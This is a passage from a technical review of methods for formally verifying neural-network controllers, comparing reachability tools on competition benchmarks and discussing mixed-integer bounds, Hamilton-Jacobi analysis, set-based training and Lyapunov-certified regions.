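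Some evidence also suggests that bounds above Hard-SAT's 0.95 were possible. *Training with Hard Constraints* includes a variant that checks the conditions only at random samples. For the pendulum and the Brownian systems in the comparison with the earlier method, this variant gave bounds of 0.997 or higher. These guarantees are weaker because the certificate's conditions may fail on a small set of states.

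*Training with Hard Constraints* suggests starting with a low requested probability and raising it in steps, which means more training each time. Neustroev and colleagues instead calculate the probability from the finished certificate. They divide the highest verified value of $V$ on the starting states by the lowest on the unsafe states and subtract the result from 1. If those values were 0.8 and 40, the certified probability would be 0.98, even if the requested probability was 0.95. The same calculation is valid for Hard-SAT's certificates and would need no further training.

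## Twelve benchmark systems checked by computing reachable states

The certificates so far use one function, or a few, to cover every state and every step, and much of the slack came from finding and checking those functions. Reachability analysis needs no such function. It begins with the permitted starting states and computes, for each control step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe. Because the guarantee is worst-case, tightness here means how large a set of starting states a tool can prove safe.

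The annual competition in which CORA takes part tests tools that compute the reachable states of closed loops with neural-network controllers. Sasaki and colleagues report that in 2026, four tools attempted twelve benchmarks on the same server. On ten of them, at least one tool proved or disproved the full claim.

### One control step at a time

Most controllers in the competition work digitally. They read the state at fixed intervals and hold their action constant in between. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, describe the procedure that CORA follows for such a loop:

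1. Enclose all states that are possible at the start of the control period.
2. Push this set through the network to enclose all actions it could output.
3. Hold the action constant and advance the plant through one period. This gives one enclosure for the end of the period and another for all the times in between.
4. Use the enclosure for the end of the period as the starting set of the next period.

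For nonlinear systems nobody can compute the exact sets, so each step adds some error. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, write the procedure as

$$\widehat{R}_{k+1} = q_k(\widehat{R}_k) \oplus E_k.$$

Here $\widehat{R}_k$ is the enclosure after $k$ steps, and $q_k$ is a polynomial that approximates one step of the closed loop on that enclosure. $E_k$ is a set that contains every possible approximation error, and $\oplus$ means adding each element of one set to each element of the other. If $\widehat{R}_k$ contains all the true states, then so does $\widehat{R}_{k+1}$, which makes the method sound over any horizon. But adding $E_k$ enlarges the next enclosure, so the next polynomial has to be accurate over a larger set, and its error usually grows too.

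A system with one state variable shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the next state is $x + u$ and the network outputs $u = -0.5x$, so the state halves at every step. If $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1, then $u$ lies between $-0.5$ and 0.5, and adding the two intervals gives a range from $-1.5$ to 1.5. The enclosure grows by half at each step because interval addition does not account for $u$ being negative whenever $x$ is positive. After ten steps it reaches from about $-58$ to 58, while the true state is within 0.001 of zero.

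### Keeping track of dependencies

The remedy is to describe the state and the action with the same variables. Let $x = \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is any number between $-1$ and 1. Then $u = -0.5\alpha$, and their sum is exactly $0.5\alpha$.

Polynomial zonotopes extend this idea to curved sets in many dimensions. A polynomial zonotope is a set of points given by a polynomial in some shared factors, plus error terms with factors of their own, and all factors range from $-1$ to 1. For example, the points

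$$(x, y) = (\alpha,\ \alpha^2 + 0.1\beta)$$

form a thin strip along a parabola. The factor $\alpha$ links the two coordinates, and $\beta$ stands for an error that affects only $y$. The strip has an area of 0.4. The smallest upright box around it has an area of 2.4, and even the smallest convex set around it has an area of 1.7.

Kochdumper and colleagues pass such a set through a network by replacing each neuron with a quadratic function and a bound on its error. For a ReLU whose input lies between $-1$ and 1, one choice is $(v+1)^2/4$. It is never too low and at most 0.25 too high, which makes its error range half as wide as that of the usual linear approximation. The network's outputs are then polynomials in the same factors as the state, so the analysis can keep track of how the action depends on the state when it computes the plant's motion.

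This precision requires squaring polynomials, which greatly increases the number of terms. A set with 10 terms in the shared factors can have 65 after one layer and 2,210 after two. CORA therefore has to merge terms, which adds slack, or switch to linear approximations in later layers. Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratic approximations only in the first two layers when they tested aircraft collision-avoidance networks with six hidden layers.

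Taylor models also keep dependencies. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval for the error. When the plant rotates a box of these errors, the tool has to draw a larger upright box around it, as with the turning square in the first section. A zonotope can rotate with the plant without growing. Kochdumper and colleagues give this as one reason why their enclosures grow more slowly. They also report that JuliaReach, which uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, loses dependencies when it converts between the two.

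The polynomial itself can be inaccurate if the set is wide. A Taylor polynomial matches a function closely around one point, but for some functions, adding terms doesn't make it accurate far from that point. For the sigmoid, a common S-shaped activation function, adding terms stops helping beyond a distance of $\pi$ from the point where the curve is steepest. Xie and Alanwar approximated a sigmoid for inputs between $-4$ and 4, where its output stays between 0 and 1. The Taylor polynomials had errors of up to 0.82 at degree 4, 2.1 at degree 8 and 700 at degree 32. Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the whole range at once, had errors of 0.031 at degree 4 and 0.0018 at degree 8.

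In closed loops, this change of polynomial made some failed proofs succeed. But Xie and Alanwar prove that it makes no difference for polynomial plants, and that for sines, cosines and exponentials it at most doubles the width a tool can handle. Splitting the range also helps. For inputs between 0 and 4, a Taylor series around 2 converges.

### Results of the four tools

Besides CORA and JuliaReach, the tools in 2026 were CROWN-Reach, which combines linear bound propagation with Taylor models, and immrax, which uses faster and simpler enclosures. The table gives their running times on ten of the benchmarks. "Unsafe" means the tool found a run that violates the specification, and a dash means the tool reported no result.

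| Benchmark (state variables) | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (6) | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.12 s | 0.49 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller (4) | 20 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | – | 66 s |
| TORA, sigmoid controller (4) | 10 | 4.7 s | 7.1 s | 0.04 s | 0.15 s |
| TORA, tanh controller (4) | 10 | 2.4 s | 5.9 s | 0.04 s | 0.12 s |
| Unicycle (4) | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | – | 7.1 s |
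| Single pendulum (2) | 20 | 4.1 s | 0.65 s | unsafe | 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, one of two controllers (4) | 20 | no proof | 67 s | – | 825 s |
| Attitude control (6) | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | unclear | 7.2 s |
| Airplane (12) | 20 | unsafe, 6.8 s | unsafe, 6.1 s | – | unsafe, 1.9 s |
| Quadrotor (12) | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking (4) | 40 | no proof | – | – | no proof |
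| Cartpole (4) | 500 | smaller start only, 227 s | no proof | – | – |

The remaining two benchmarks are a robot navigation task, whose two controllers are discussed in the next section, and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each tool that took part in the collision-avoidance benchmark needed less than half a second per case.

The results for immrax are not fully comparable with those of the other three tools because it models a different system, in which the network reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. The single pendulum misses its target under continuous control, but the other three tools prove that it reaches the target when the network reacts at fixed intervals. For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as a violation in their table but write in the text that the tool verified the benchmark.

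The airplane has as many state variables as the quadrotor, but every tool run on it finished within seven seconds. Its controller is unsafe, and one unsafe run is enough to show this, whereas a proof of safety has to cover all runs at once. JuliaReach found a violation within seven control periods by starting from the highest value of each variable.

Crude methods are enough when the safety margin is large. In the cruise-control task, the two cars start at least 79 apart, and the required distance is initially about 52. The bounds from immrax held for all 50 control steps and took a small fraction of CORA's time to compute.

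### The size of the starting set

The quadrotor's controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Over a five-second horizon, it must bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there. The three position and three velocity variables each start anywhere between $-0.4$ and 0.4, and the other six variables start at zero.

CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 3,466 seconds, about 100 times as long, even though it processed the pieces in parallel. It divided three of the six variables into eight parts each and a fourth into two, and left the other two undivided. Dividing all six into eight parts would have made 262,144 pieces.

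JuliaReach could prove the claim only for starting values between $-0.004$ and 0.004. This is a hundredth of the required range in each of six variables, or

$$\left(\frac{0.004}{0.4}\right)^6 = 10^{-12}$$

of the volume. Since the other tools proved that the whole set is safe, the missing part is entirely slack. Covering the full set with pieces of this size, at JuliaReach's 9.5 seconds each, would take about 300,000 years on one processor. Larger pieces might also have worked, because Sasaki and colleagues do not state that 0.004 is the largest range JuliaReach can handle.

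A tool can fail completely on one starting set and succeed easily on a smaller one because approximation errors grow faster than the set does. A linear approximation of a smooth curve over a range of radius $r$ has an error roughly proportional to $r^2$. Suppose the true system halves the radius at every step and the approximation adds $r^2$:

$$r_{k+1} = 0.5\,r_k + r_k^2.$$

An enclosure with a starting radius of 0.4 shrinks to 0.13 after five steps and continues towards zero, while one with a starting radius of 0.6 grows to 2.7 in the same number of steps and then diverges. The threshold between the two outcomes is a starting radius of 0.5. Cutting the larger set in half would put both pieces below this threshold, so the proof for each piece could succeed.

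### What splitting costs

The next table shows how many pieces the tools needed. It includes NNV, which took part in 2025 but not in 2026. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives NNV's results on the same benchmarks and hardware.

| Benchmark | Tool | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU controller | CROWN-Reach | 12 | 2.9 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | JuliaReach | 240 | 66 s |
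| TORA, sigmoid controller | JuliaReach | 1 | 0.15 s |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | NNV (2025) | 384 | 118 s |
| TORA, tanh controller | JuliaReach | 1 | 0.12 s |
| TORA, tanh controller | NNV (2025) | 768 | 64 s |
| Single pendulum | JuliaReach | 12 | 4.1 s |
| Single pendulum | NNV (2025) | 1,400 | 99 s |
| Double pendulum | CROWN-Reach | 225 | 67 s |
| Double pendulum | JuliaReach | 72 | 825 s |

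Tighter enclosures usually require fewer pieces, but the number of pieces doesn't reliably predict running time. On the double pendulum, JuliaReach used a third as many pieces as CROWN-Reach but took twelve times as long. It spent about 11 seconds on each piece, with a much stricter error tolerance than it used on TORA. CORA stopped after 5.6 seconds without completing the same task, although it was by far the fastest tool on the quadrotor.

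The TORA tasks differ in more than the type of controller, so these rows don't show that ReLU controllers are harder to verify than smooth ones. JuliaReach needed 240 pieces for the ReLU controller and only one for each of the other two. But the ReLU task requires the system to stay inside a large box for 20 seconds, while the others require it to reach a small goal within 5 seconds. The starting ranges for the ReLU task are also 0.1 wide in all four variables, compared with 0.02 or 0.03 for the others, so the starting set has more than 400 times the volume.

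Most of JuliaReach's extra work seems to come from this difference. Each of its 240 pieces measures about 0.025 by 0.025 by 0.033 by 0.02, close to the size of the entire starting set in the other tasks. A piece took 0.27 seconds, about twice as long as a whole run with one of the smooth controllers, but it covered twice as many control steps. Measuring the effect of neuron type would require testing all three controllers on the same specification.

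Splitting the starting set also helps when safe runs pass on different sides of an obstacle. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that passes an obstacle on the left or the right, depending on where it starts. A single convex enclosure that contains both paths also contains the obstacle between them, so the proof fails even if every run is safe. A better approximation of the network would not fix this, but splitting can separate the two paths. Rober and colleagues instead work backwards from the obstacle and check whether any starting state could lead to it.

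### Control frequency

Cartpole has only four state variables, but it was among the hardest benchmarks. The controller has to move the cart to the middle of its track and the pole upright within 8 seconds, then hold them there until the 10-second mark. CORA succeeded only after the range of each starting variable was cut to 40 per cent of its original width, which left $0.4^4$, or 2.6 per cent, of the original volume of starting states. The results for CROWN-Reach include a failed attempt at a task called "Balancing", which appears to be the same one.

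Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps are the cause. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a run has 500 control steps, ten times as many as for the quadrotor. Each step adds another pass through the network and another approximation error. If each step made the enclosure 1 per cent wider than necessary, the enclosure would be 1.6 times as wide as necessary after 50 steps and 145 times as wide after 500.

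The specification probably contributes too. The cart's position and the pole's angle start within 0.1 of zero and must end within 0.001, so the enclosure has to shrink by a factor of 100 in those variables. A tool that adds even a small fixed error at each step may never shrink the enclosure that much. None of the benchmarks varies the control frequency alone, so the competition results don't separate the two effects.

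How a tool handles time can also matter at the end of a run. The unicycle, a simple model of a car, reaches its goal only at the last moment, so it is still outside the goal for part of the last time interval. JuliaReach therefore evaluated its enclosure at exactly 10 seconds instead of over that whole interval.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

No tool has proved the spacecraft-docking benchmark for its full starting set. One craft approaches another, and its speed must satisfy

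$$\text{speed} \le 0.2 + 2n \cdot \text{distance}, \qquad n = 0.001027,$$

for 40 seconds. The plant is linear and has four state variables. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition. Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, so a tool has to compare two curved quantities and can't simply check whether a box lies inside another box.

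The starting set may be a further reason. Both coordinates of the position start between 70 and 106, and both velocities between $-0.28$ and 0.28. In the worst corner, the distance is 99 and the speed is 0.396, while the limit is 0.403. This margin is less than 2 per cent, so an enclosure that overestimates the speed by more than that will fail immediately.

JuliaReach's partial result fits this explanation. With the velocity ranges cut in half, which leaves a quarter of the original volume, it proved the same nonlinear specification in seven seconds. The highest starting speed in this smaller set is 0.198, about half the limit. CORA had a different problem, which a simpler specification would not have prevented. Its enclosure of the position grew uncontrollably over the 40 seconds, although the simulated runs looked stable.

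### Faster tools, same proofs

The benchmarks and the hardware were the same in 2025 and 2026, and the outcomes hardly changed. The main difference was in JuliaReach's running times:

| Benchmark | 2025 | 2026 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU controller | 232 s | 66 s | 72% |
| Double pendulum | 2,399 s | 825 s | 66% |
| Single pendulum | 11.1 s | 4.1 s | 63% |
| Unicycle | 16.3 s | 7.1 s | 57% |

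JuliaReach's developers had rewritten their Taylor-model software, partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old version down. The enclosures did not get tighter. JuliaReach used the same reduced starting ranges for the quadrotor and the docking task in both years, and CORA again needed Cartpole's ranges cut to 40 per cent. Extra speed does little to tighten the enclosures when a tool has to split many variables. A tool that runs three times as fast can process three times as many pieces in the same time, but with six variables each piece is only about 17 per cent narrower.

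The controllers are also small, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Sasaki and colleagues point out that verifiers can handle larger networks in isolation. In a closed loop, however, the tool has to pass the growing enclosure through the network again at every control step.

### Exact bounds from mixed-integer programs

If the plant is linear and the network uses ReLUs, a tool can avoid enclosures altogether and treat several steps of the loop as one optimisation problem. Each neuron gets a yes/no variable $s$ that records whether it is on. With an input $v$ between $l$ and $u$, the output $z$ has to satisfy

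$$z \ge v, \qquad z \le v - l(1-s), \qquad 0 \le z \le us.$$

These conditions make $z = v$ when $s = 1$ and $z = 0$ when $s = 0$. Solving the resulting mixed-integer program gives the exact maximum of any chosen combination of state variables after the last step.

The solver searches by branch and bound, repeatedly letting $s$ take any value between 0 and 1 to get a quick estimate. This relaxation gives the same upper line for the ReLU as in the first section, so it is loose when $l$ and $u$ are far apart. Tightening $l$ and $u$ beforehand takes time but shortens the search. In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) measured this trade-off on a system with four state variables.

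The 100 trained controllers each have six layers of 10 neurons, so looking four steps ahead involves 240 neurons in total. The gap in the table is the difference between the relaxed answer and the exact one. The solver had a one-hour limit for each problem, and the solving times are averages over the problems that every method solved.

| How the limits were computed | Gap | Time for the limits | Time to solve | Solved |
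|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2,217,424% | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 |
| Linear bound propagation | 463,992% | 1.4 s | 933 s | 73 |
| Linear bounds with optimised slopes | 8,302% | 65 s | 572 s | 82 |
| Linear programs | 5,016% | 9.4 s | 423 s | 86 |
| Linear programs with a tighter relaxation | 3,134% | 85 s | 272 s | 96 |
| Mixed-integer programs | 40% | 1,126 s | 5.7 s | 100 |

The last row uses exact limits for every neuron, which requires solving two mixed-integer programs per neuron. For bounding the final states in a single direction, the linear programs with a tighter relaxation were fastest overall, at 357 seconds. But because the limits can be reused for each new direction, the exact limits save time for an engineer who wants bounds in four or more directions.

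Depth matters more than the number of neurons. Sosnin and Tsay also tested controllers with all 60 neurons in a single layer. The solver finished all 100 problems with every method, and even with interval limits it took only 63 seconds on average.

They also plotted how the limits change over three steps. A well-trained controller brings the state back towards its target, so the true ranges shrink with time. Only the exact limits shrank, while all the others grew exponentially, as the intervals did in the one-variable example. The limits from the tighter methods still grew much more slowly than those from plain intervals.

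### Working backwards on a grid

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability avoids the growing enclosure in another way. It computes a value for each state on a grid, working backwards from the end of the horizon as the recursion for the random walk did, but with the worst case in place of the average. Let $\ell(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the nearest unsafe state, with negative values inside the unsafe set. For a short time step $\delta$, the value at time $t$ is approximately

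$$V(x,t) = \min\Big(\ell(x),\ \min_{e}\, V\big(x + \delta f(x, \pi(x+e)),\ t+\delta\big)\Big),$$

where $f$ now gives the rate at which the state changes and $e$ is the error in the controller's estimate of the state. $V$ is the closest the system can come to danger if an attacker chooses the errors. States with $V > 0$ are safe. As $\delta$ goes to zero, the recursion becomes a differential equation, which gives the method its name.

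The inner minimum is hard to compute when $\pi$ is a neural network. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN to bound the actions that the network could choose at each grid state for any permitted error, then takes the worst action within those bounds. This avoids overstating safety but adds slack, because the network may never output some of those actions. The grid also introduces numerical error, which a strict proof would have to bound.

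They compared their method with NNV on a rover with three state variables, a controller with two layers of 128 neurons, and position errors of up to 0.5 metres in each direction. Both methods computed the set of states from which the rover might hit an obstacle, so a smaller set is a tighter result.

| Horizon | Hamilton-Jacobi | NNV | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.9 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.4 |
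| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.8 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.2 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the growing ratio to the boxes that NNV draws around its sets at every step, but these boxes account for only part of the difference. In a slower mode without them, NNV's set was still 2.04 times as large at one second, and after that the number of sets grew too fast for the computation to continue.

The Hamilton-Jacobi computation was also faster here. It took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor, including 17 seconds to bound the network, while NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores.

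Simulation was less reliable. For a rover controller stored as a table, Lin and colleagues could compute the worst case by trying every possible action, and they compared it with 10,000 random runs from each grid state. The random runs missed many unsafe states. More runs would probably not have helped, because the estimates had already settled after a tenth of them.

In another test, an aircraft taxiing on a runway had to follow the centre line without leaving the runway, using a network's estimates of its position and heading. The method proved the controller safe for errors up to a limit that covered 99.68 per cent of those observed in testing. When the limit was raised to cover 99.7 per cent, the same controller was unsafe. Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis with other controller settings and found some that were safe at the larger limit. Each run took at most two seconds on a grid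 of about a million points.

Such grids are practical only for small systems. At 100 points per variable, the rover's three variables need a million points. When Lin and colleagues let the errors grow over time, they also needed bounds on the network at each of 100 points in time, which made 100 million combinations. Computing these bounds took about 30 minutes.

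## One robot with two controllers, one trained to be verifiable

Most of the competition's benchmarks differ in plant, controller and specification, so it is hard to tell which of these made a proof difficult. The navigation task varies only how the controller was trained. Sasaki and colleagues include it to compare how training schemes affect verifiability.

A robot drives across a plane. Its state is two position coordinates, a heading and a speed, and every 0.2 seconds the controller sets the turning rate and the acceleration. The robot starts at rest in a square 0.2 wide around the point (3, 3). Six seconds later, it must be in a square 1 wide around the origin. An obstacle fills the square from (1, 1) to (2, 2), on the straight line between start and goal.

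Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning, which updates the network on individual states, and the other was trained on whole sets of states.

| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, with repeated splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
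| immrax | no result reported | 33 s, 225 pieces |

As in the other benchmarks, immrax modelled a controller that reacts continuously.

Two tools proved the standard controller safe, so JuliaReach failed to verify it only because its bounds were too loose. Splitting the starting square into smaller pieces removes this looseness, but the standard controller needs many pieces. CROWN-Reach had to use pieces of 0.005 by 0.0125 for it, while pieces of 0.04 by 0.04 were enough for the set-trained controller.

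### Training on sets of states

The method comes from Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It builds on a common type of reinforcement learning that trains two networks together. The actor is the controller, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from an action. Standard training adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic rates more highly. The set-based version works as follows:

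1. Draw a box of radius $\epsilon$ around the current state, to cover every reading that bounded noise could produce.
2. Push the box through the actor to enclose all the actions it could output.
3. Carry out the action at the centre of the enclosure, with some random exploration, and record the reward.
4. Update the actor so that the centre moves towards better actions and the enclosure shrinks.

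*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) had already used the idea on networks without a plant. For a network that should output a target value $y$, Wendl and colleagues use the loss

$$\tfrac12 (c-y)^2 + \frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,\ln d,$$

where $c$ is the centre of the output enclosure, $d$ is its width and $\eta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The critic uses this loss, and the actor uses the same kind of penalty with the critic's rating in place of the squared error.

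The penalty makes the controller less sensitive, meaning that its action changes less when the reading changes. Suppose a controller outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$ and should output 2 when the reading $x$ is 1. Both $w=4$, $b=-2$ and $w=1$, $b=1$ achieve this, so standard training at this one state doesn't favour either pair. But if the reading can be off by 0.1, the first controller's output ranges from 1.6 to 2.4 and the second's only from 1.9 to 2.1, so the penalty favours the second.

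In this example the neuron is always on and the enclosure is exact, so the penalty narrows the true range of actions. When a neuron is unstable, the penalty also reduces slack. With $w=4$ and $b=-4$, the same readings give true outputs from 0 to 0.4, but a standard zonotope enclosure runs from $-0.2$ to 0.4. With $w=1$ and $b=-1$, the true outputs run from 0 to 0.1 and the enclosure from $-0.05$ to 0.1, so the slack falls from 0.2 to 0.05.

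These gains compound in a closed loop. In the previous section's one-variable loop, with the controller $u=-0.5x$, the interval enclosure reached about 58 in each direction after ten steps. With the less sensitive controller $u=-0.1x$, it reaches only 2.6. However, the controller that is easier to verify is also slower, and after ten steps the true state shrinks only to 0.35 of its starting value, instead of below 0.001.

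Some tasks also require sensitivity. If the neuron should output 2 at a reading of 1 and 6 at a reading of 2, only $w=4$ produces both outputs, so any penalty on the width reduces accuracy.

The set-trained controller was also easier to verify with tools that compute enclosures differently from CORA, in which Wendl and colleagues implemented their method. This suggests that the training does more than fit the network to CORA's way of computing sets. CORA did gain the most on the navigation task, with a proof about 180 times as fast, compared with six times for CROWN-Reach. In their own comparison, Wendl and colleagues also tried NNV, which verified the set-trained controller in 1,903 seconds but could not verify the standard one.

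### What the controller loses

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) penalises the size of the closed loop's reachable sets over a whole run. The penalty is $\log(1+V)$, where $V$ is the sum of the enclosure widths over all steps and state variables. Because the penalty includes the plant, it can stay low for a sensitive controller whose corrections bring the states closer together. Large sets make early training unstable, so training starts with one-step runs and gradually lengthens them.

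Shen and Chou tested networks for a quadrotor and for a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, using 1,000 random starting sets. The penalty made the enclosures much tighter and the tracking or prediction slightly worse. They also simulated 64 states from each starting set to estimate the true spread. The specially trained networks' enclosures were much closer to this estimate than the ordinary networks' were, which suggests that the training reduced slack as well as the true spread.

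Long horizons were still a problem. When quadrotor runs were five times as long, the enclosure grew without limit in 42 per cent of them. In the other runs, the median enclosure had 18.6 times the volume of the sampled set. Splitting the starting ranges of the three angles cut the share of runs with unlimited growth to 24 per cent and the median for the other runs to 6.2 times.

Wendl and colleagues measured performance by a certified lower bound on the total reward under the worst permitted noise. With set-based training, they could verify controllers at perturbation radii up to nine times as large as with other training. Three kinds of adversarial training, which expose the network to individual bad readings, gave no such improvement. Controllers from two of these methods did better than standard ones when tested with the attack used in their training, but their certified bounds were no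 higher.

Training for verifiability hurt performance most clearly on a quadrotor that only moves up and down. The controller with the strongest certified bounds at large radii flew more slowly and reached its target altitude later. With little or no noise, it could score lower than a standard controller. Raising the penalty weight $\eta$ strengthened this effect, and very high weights slowed learning or kept it from producing a good controller.

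A milder version penalises the spread in the critic's rating, so it discourages sensitivity only where it affects the expected reward. Combining the two penalties recovered the performance at small radii and kept much of the robustness at large ones, but the critic then has to process sets too. On the navigation task, ten training epochs took 2.4 seconds with standard training, 4.4 seconds with the penalty on actions and 12.4 seconds when both networks processed sets. If an epoch is one of the 2,000 training episodes, the penalty on actions adds about 400 seconds, which is roughly the time CORA saved in a single proof.

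### Certified regions of attraction

Another measure of the benefit of such training is the size of the region in which a controller provably works. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to its target state. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function $V$, a kind of energy that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and lower after every step. If a verifier confirms that $V$ decreases throughout a box, a set of the form $V(x)<c$ inside that box is a certified part of the region of attraction, provided the system cannot leave that set.

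Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train the controller and the Lyapunov function together. The controller first learns to imitate a classical linear controller, then the Lyapunov function adapts to the controller, and finally both train on states that violate the Lyapunov conditions. A mixed-integer program checks that the Lyapunov function decreases in every grid cell, except in a small area around the target, where the decrease is too small to verify reliably.

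They compared several kinds of Lyapunov function, including a quadratic one, an ordinary network and a PLNet. A PLNet is a network whose structure keeps $V$ between two quadratic functions, so $V$ is positive away from the target. They tested these on a pendulum and a vehicle that follows a circular path, each with two state variables. The table gives average areas and times.

| System | Lyapunov function | Initial region | Expanded region | Total time |
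|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PLNet | 132 | 821 | 259 s |
| Pendulum | Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 159 s |
| Pendulum | Ordinary network | 40 | 194 | 243 s |
| Path tracking | PLNet | 13.6 | 24.2 | 156 s |
| Path tracking | Quadratic | 12.1 | 55.8 | 73 s |
| Path tracking | Ordinary network | 9.8 | 16.0 | 135 s |

Expanding the certified regions requires no further training. The verifier checks the decrease condition in successive rings around the original box until a check fails, then looks for the largest region that fits in the bigger box. For the pendulum's PLNets, this took 137 seconds on average and made the certified area six times as large. The controllers did not change, so the first certificate was loose and left out most of the expanded area. More complex functions did not always certify larger areas; on path tracking, the quadratic function's final area was more than twice the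 PLNet's.

The shape of the region explains some of these differences. A PLNet satisfies

$$\frac{\mu^2}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2 \le V(x) \le \frac{\nu^2}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2,$$

so the boundary of the certified region lies between two circles whose radii differ by a factor of $\nu/\mu$. With a large ratio the region can be long and thin, and it then touches the edge of the box while most of the box is still empty. In single runs on the pendulum, a ratio of 2 gave an expanded area of 1,511 and a ratio of 32 gave 232. The vehicle's area was also largest at a ratio of 2, but showed no steady trend at higher ratios. Ledesma Martin and Pauli warn that a very small ratio may leave the function too little flexibility to train at all.

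*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the verifier's bounds during training. The method divides the box of interest into smaller boxes, bounds the worst violation of the Lyapunov conditions in each with linear bound propagation, and trains the controller and Lyapunov function to reduce these bounds. After every pass through the data, it splits the boxes that still fail. A further penalty keeps the certified region from shrinking to almost nothing, which would satisfy the conditions trivially. After training, alpha-beta-CROWN starts its proof from the boxes already split.

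The next table compares this with an earlier method by Yang and colleagues, which trains only on individual counterexamples. Both quadrotors move in a vertical plane. In the eight-variable version, the controller has to estimate the state from distance sensors, and the estimation errors count as extra state variables.

| System (state variables) | Region, earlier | Region, new | Proof time, earlier | Proof time, new | Total time, earlier | Total time, new |
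|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 239 | 505 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 8.9 min | 1.7 min |
| Path tracking (2) | 18.3 | 20.8 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 13.1 min | 3.4 min |
| Quadrotor (6) | 3.29 | 54.4 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 1.24 h | 1.51 h |
| Quadrotor with sensors (8) | $6.7\times10^{-9}$ | $1.1\times10^{-6}$ | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 9.0 h | 2.8 h |

For the six-variable quadrotor, the proof became 80 times as fast, but training took 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes, and the total time rose. The number of boxes grew from about 46,000 to 29 million during training. Reusing these boxes in the proof also saved time. Without them, the proof took 144 seconds, and the one for the eight-variable system did not finish in 12 hours.

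The certified share of the box falls steeply as the number of variables grows, from 88 per cent for the pendulum to 1 per cent for the six-variable quadrotor. The quadrotor's Lyapunov function is quadratic, so its certified region is an ellipsoid, possibly cut off by the box. Even the largest ellipsoid that fits inside a six-dimensional box fills only 8 per cent of it. Nobody knows how much of the remaining volume the controller can handle.

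Both studies use the same pendulum, the same original box and controllers of the same size. Shi and colleagues certified an area of 505 in that box, while Ledesma Martin and Pauli's PLNets averaged 132 before expansion. Part of the difference may come from the rules for choosing a region. Ledesma Martin and Pauli accept a region only if the whole set $V(x)<c$ lies inside the box. Shi and colleagues let the box cut the set off, as long as no next state falls outside the box, as does the tutorial by Li and colleagues. Neither study of trained regions measures how quickly or smoothly the controllers reach the target, so any loss of performance there is unknown.

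### The controller one already had

Training for verifiability does not help an engineer verify an existing controller, because it produces a different controller and the proof applies only to that one. CORA still takes 412 seconds to verify the standard navigation controller, and JuliaReach still cannot verify it. Tightness is also hard to judge from the results, as it was for the jointly trained certificates for reaching a goal. The published figures do not show how much of the quadrotor's increase from 3.29 to 54.4 came from a larger true region and how much from a closer certificate.

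A safety proof only has to cover the controller that the machine will use. If engineers can retrain the controller and the new one does the job well enough, they don't need a proof for the old one. Retraining can also remove real faults. When Wendl and colleagues added small errors to the state readings in their navigation task, the robot with the standard controller hit the obstacle.

This reply is convincing only if someone checks the new controller's performance, and it fails when the controller can't be changed, for example because another company supplied it. The remaining options are to split the starting set or improve the certificate. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's expansion improves the certificate without changing the controller. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies set-based training to the barrier function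 instead of the controller. For large networks, a compromise is to freeze one part of the network and retrain only the part that follows, as *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) does for camera-based robots.

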